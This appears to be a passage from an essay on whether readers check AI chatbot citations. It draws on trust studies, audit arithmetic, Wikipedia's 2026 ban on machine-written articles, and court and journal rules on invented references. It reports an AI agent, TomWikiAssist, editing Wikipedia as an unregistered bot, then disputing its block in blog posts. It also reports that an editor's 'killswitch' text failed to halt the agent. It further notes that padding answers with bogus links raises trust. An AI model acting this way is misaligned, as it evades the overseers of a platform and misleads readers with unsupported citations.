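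Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. More people agreed with the wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm manner.

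The British survey suggests that a respected source can also discourage checking. About a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt no need when they completely distrusted it. A false claim attributed to a trusted newspaper may therefore be especially likely to go unchecked.

### Citations that reassure without supporting anything

If readers rarely open citations, a bad one could be as persuasive as a good one. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and chose the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win.

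The researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. In their statistical model, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning votes as citations that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

This is only a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been longer or more thorough, and users liked longer answers. They voted for the answer they preferred, which may not be the one they trusted most.

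In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and be more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or broken, invalid or made up.

The effect varied by topic. It was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs that AI might replace, but not for the one about vaccines. Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed the model's confidence in each part of its answer. This lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as certain. A developer who wanted only to be trusted would therefore add links, good or bad, and hide the model's uncertainty.

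Ding and colleagues got a slightly more encouraging result. Their 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some got citations to relevant web pages, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, but by less than relevant ones. One citation raised trust as much as five.

When participants checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking seems to have removed the extra trust that a bad citation brings, though there were few such cases and sceptical people may have been more likely to check. The random links were also easy to spot, because a question about the Moon might come with a link about cooking. Plausible invented links, like some of those in Li and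 Aral's experiment, are probably harder to notice.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to help users judge the output of a tool that extracts data from documents: the full source, selected passages, and a language model's explanation. Participants who saw explanations worked faster but were less likely to notice errors. A developer should therefore show people the passage itself, for the same reason that an automatic checker should not see the writer's explanation.

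Showing users the evidence may still not change how much they rely on a language model. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Its users trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

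### One reader or a hundred

Wikipedia has never needed most of its readers to check citations, because many people read the same page. Suppose each reader checks a given citation with probability 1%, which is about how often Pew's participants clicked a link in a summary. If readers decide independently, the chance that at least one of n readers checks it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Finding a fault helps other readers only if somebody also reports or corrects it. The last column assumes that one checker in ten would do so:

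| Number of readers | Chance that somebody checks | Chance that somebody checks and would report a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A private chatbot answer normally has one reader, so it stays in the top row. A hundred such answers would get one check between them on average, the same as one citation on a shared page with 100 readers. But a reader who finds a fault on the shared page can correct it for everyone who comes later. In a private chat, finding the fault helps only that user, and the agent may give the next user the same bad citation.

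The difference is larger if some people always check and others never do, as Yazan and colleagues found. Suppose 1% of people check everything and the rest check nothing. A page with 100 randomly chosen readers still has a 63% chance of being checked. But someone who reads 100 private answers now has only a 1% chance of checking any of them, instead of 63%.

The calculation makes Wikipedia look better than it is in some ways. Many of its articles have few readers, and the readers of an article about an obscure hobby may all believe the same myth. People may also assume that someone else has checked a popular page. But editors monitor recent changes, so they can check a new citation before ordinary readers see it.

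### Replacing the missing readers

Developers can make up for the lack of readers in several ways, but only an automatic checker built into the agent can examine every private answer before its user sees it. The checker's mistakes are as private as the agent's, though, so someone outside the conversation still has to measure how often it fails.

Sampled audits can do this without depending on users at all. Suppose 2% of an agent's links lead to pages that never existed, which is the top of the range that Amani and colleagues found. The chance that a random sample of 150 links includes at least one of them is:

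1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organisation, which trains new Wikipedia editors, spot-checked their work to make sure their citations were real.

A random audit is much worse at finding rare errors. If one citation in 10,000 supported a lethal drug dose, a sample of 150 would have only a 1.5% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore take extra samples from medical and legal answers. An audit also comes too late for a user who has already acted on a bad answer, unless the developer records who received it and can send a correction.

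If developers published logs of their agents' answers, more people would read those answers. If 100 people ask an agent how a new tax works, the developer could publish one answer with its sources, much like an encyclopedia article, show it to all of them and let anyone report a fault. This would not work for a question about the user's own illness or divorce, because removing the name might not hide who asked. For such questions, the developer could publish only the general claims and their citations, though an unusual claim might still identify somebody.

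Citations may also improve answers even when nobody opens them, because a writer who might be caught takes more care. If a writer gains g from a false citation, and somebody detects it with probability q, the penalty must exceed g/q for the writer to lose on average. That is 100 times the gain with one reader and a 1% chance of detection, but only about 1.6 times the gain if 100 readers raise the chance to 63%.

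A language model has no career or savings to lose, so the penalty for a failed citation has to fall on the people who build it, run it or put their names to its output. Institutions that publish or judge written work have mostly taken this approach.

### Wikipedia's rule against machine-written articles

On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a rule that prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the previous guideline covered only new articles generated from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the new rule, and support was overwhelming. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated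 articles, AI may only assist*.

English Wikipedia's rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some after review, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that a model can change a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it. Editors seem to have tightened the first exception within days. Adair's article of 23 March quotes "refinements", while Boing Boing's of 27 March has "basic copyedits".

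Earlier that month, while the older rules still applied, an agent called TomWikiAssist had chosen subjects, researched them and written articles, including one on Constitutional AI, a method of training language models. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). A volunteer noticed the articles and contacted the account, which replied that it was an AI. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, then blocked it for breaking the rule against unregistered bots, according to ForkLog.

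The agent later objected to the ban in blog posts, writing in one that its edits "cited verifiable sources", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Even if this was true, it did not answer the objection, because an unregistered bot breaks the rules whatever its citations.

The main argument for such rules is that agents can write faster than volunteers can check. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". If an agent added 50 articles a day with 20 citations each, and each citation took three minutes to check, volunteers would need 50 hours to check one day's output. The burden of proof is on whoever adds a claim, but when a footnote looks good, the work of checking it falls to everybody else.

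The rule also keeps out some well-sourced text. An editor may not use a machine-written draft even after personally checking every citation, although the verifiability policy allows a well-sourced sentence whoever wrote it. The rule is also hard to enforce, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors can't count on stopping an agent directly, either. According to Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the ‘I’m being censored’ playbook*, one editor tried a "killswitch", a piece of text meant to halt any agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, but it did not work on TomWikiAssist. In practice, Wikipedia has to hold the editor or the bot's operator responsible.

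### Who answers for an invented citation?

Courts put the responsibility on the lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

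Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. Castel also said the outcome would have been different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when the other side first raised it, instead of standing by the decisions they had cited.

Penalties can be much heavier than a fine. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales listed options ranging from publicly reprimanding a lawyer to referring them to the police.

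A court is close to an ideal setting for deterring false citations, because an opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every case. Even so, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of instances by the end of 2025. Some of the people involved had no lawyer and may not have known that a chatbot could invent a judgment, in which case the threat of a fine could not have deterred them.

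Research publishers hold authors responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow an AI tool to be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Humans must take responsibility for anything they submit, including the references. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a similar policy in 2023, under which everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however they produced them.

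Conferences can also reject the paper. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, announced in November 2025 that they considered authors responsible for a breach of the code of ethics if their papers contained invented references. They were rejecting such papers without completing the review. This is a serious penalty for a researcher who has spent a year on the work. Detection is less certain than in court, because reviewers are usually unpaid and, unlike opposing lawyers, have no case to win by finding a false citation. A publisher should therefore run software that looks up every reference before a paper reaches reviewers. The software would catch invented papers, but not real papers that fail to support the claim.

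When someone asks a chatbot a private question, no opposing lawyer, reviewer or fellow editor checks the answer, and usually nobody has signed it. Google has argued in a legal dispute over false claims in its AI Overviews that people can verify the sources themselves, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. People can do this, but the browsing data suggest that very few will.

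It would make more sense to divide responsibility between users and the developer by what each can see. Users know which claims they are about to act on or put their names to, so they should check those. Only the developer can see how often citations fail across millions of conversations, so it should measure the rate, publish it and correct any answers it finds to be wrong.
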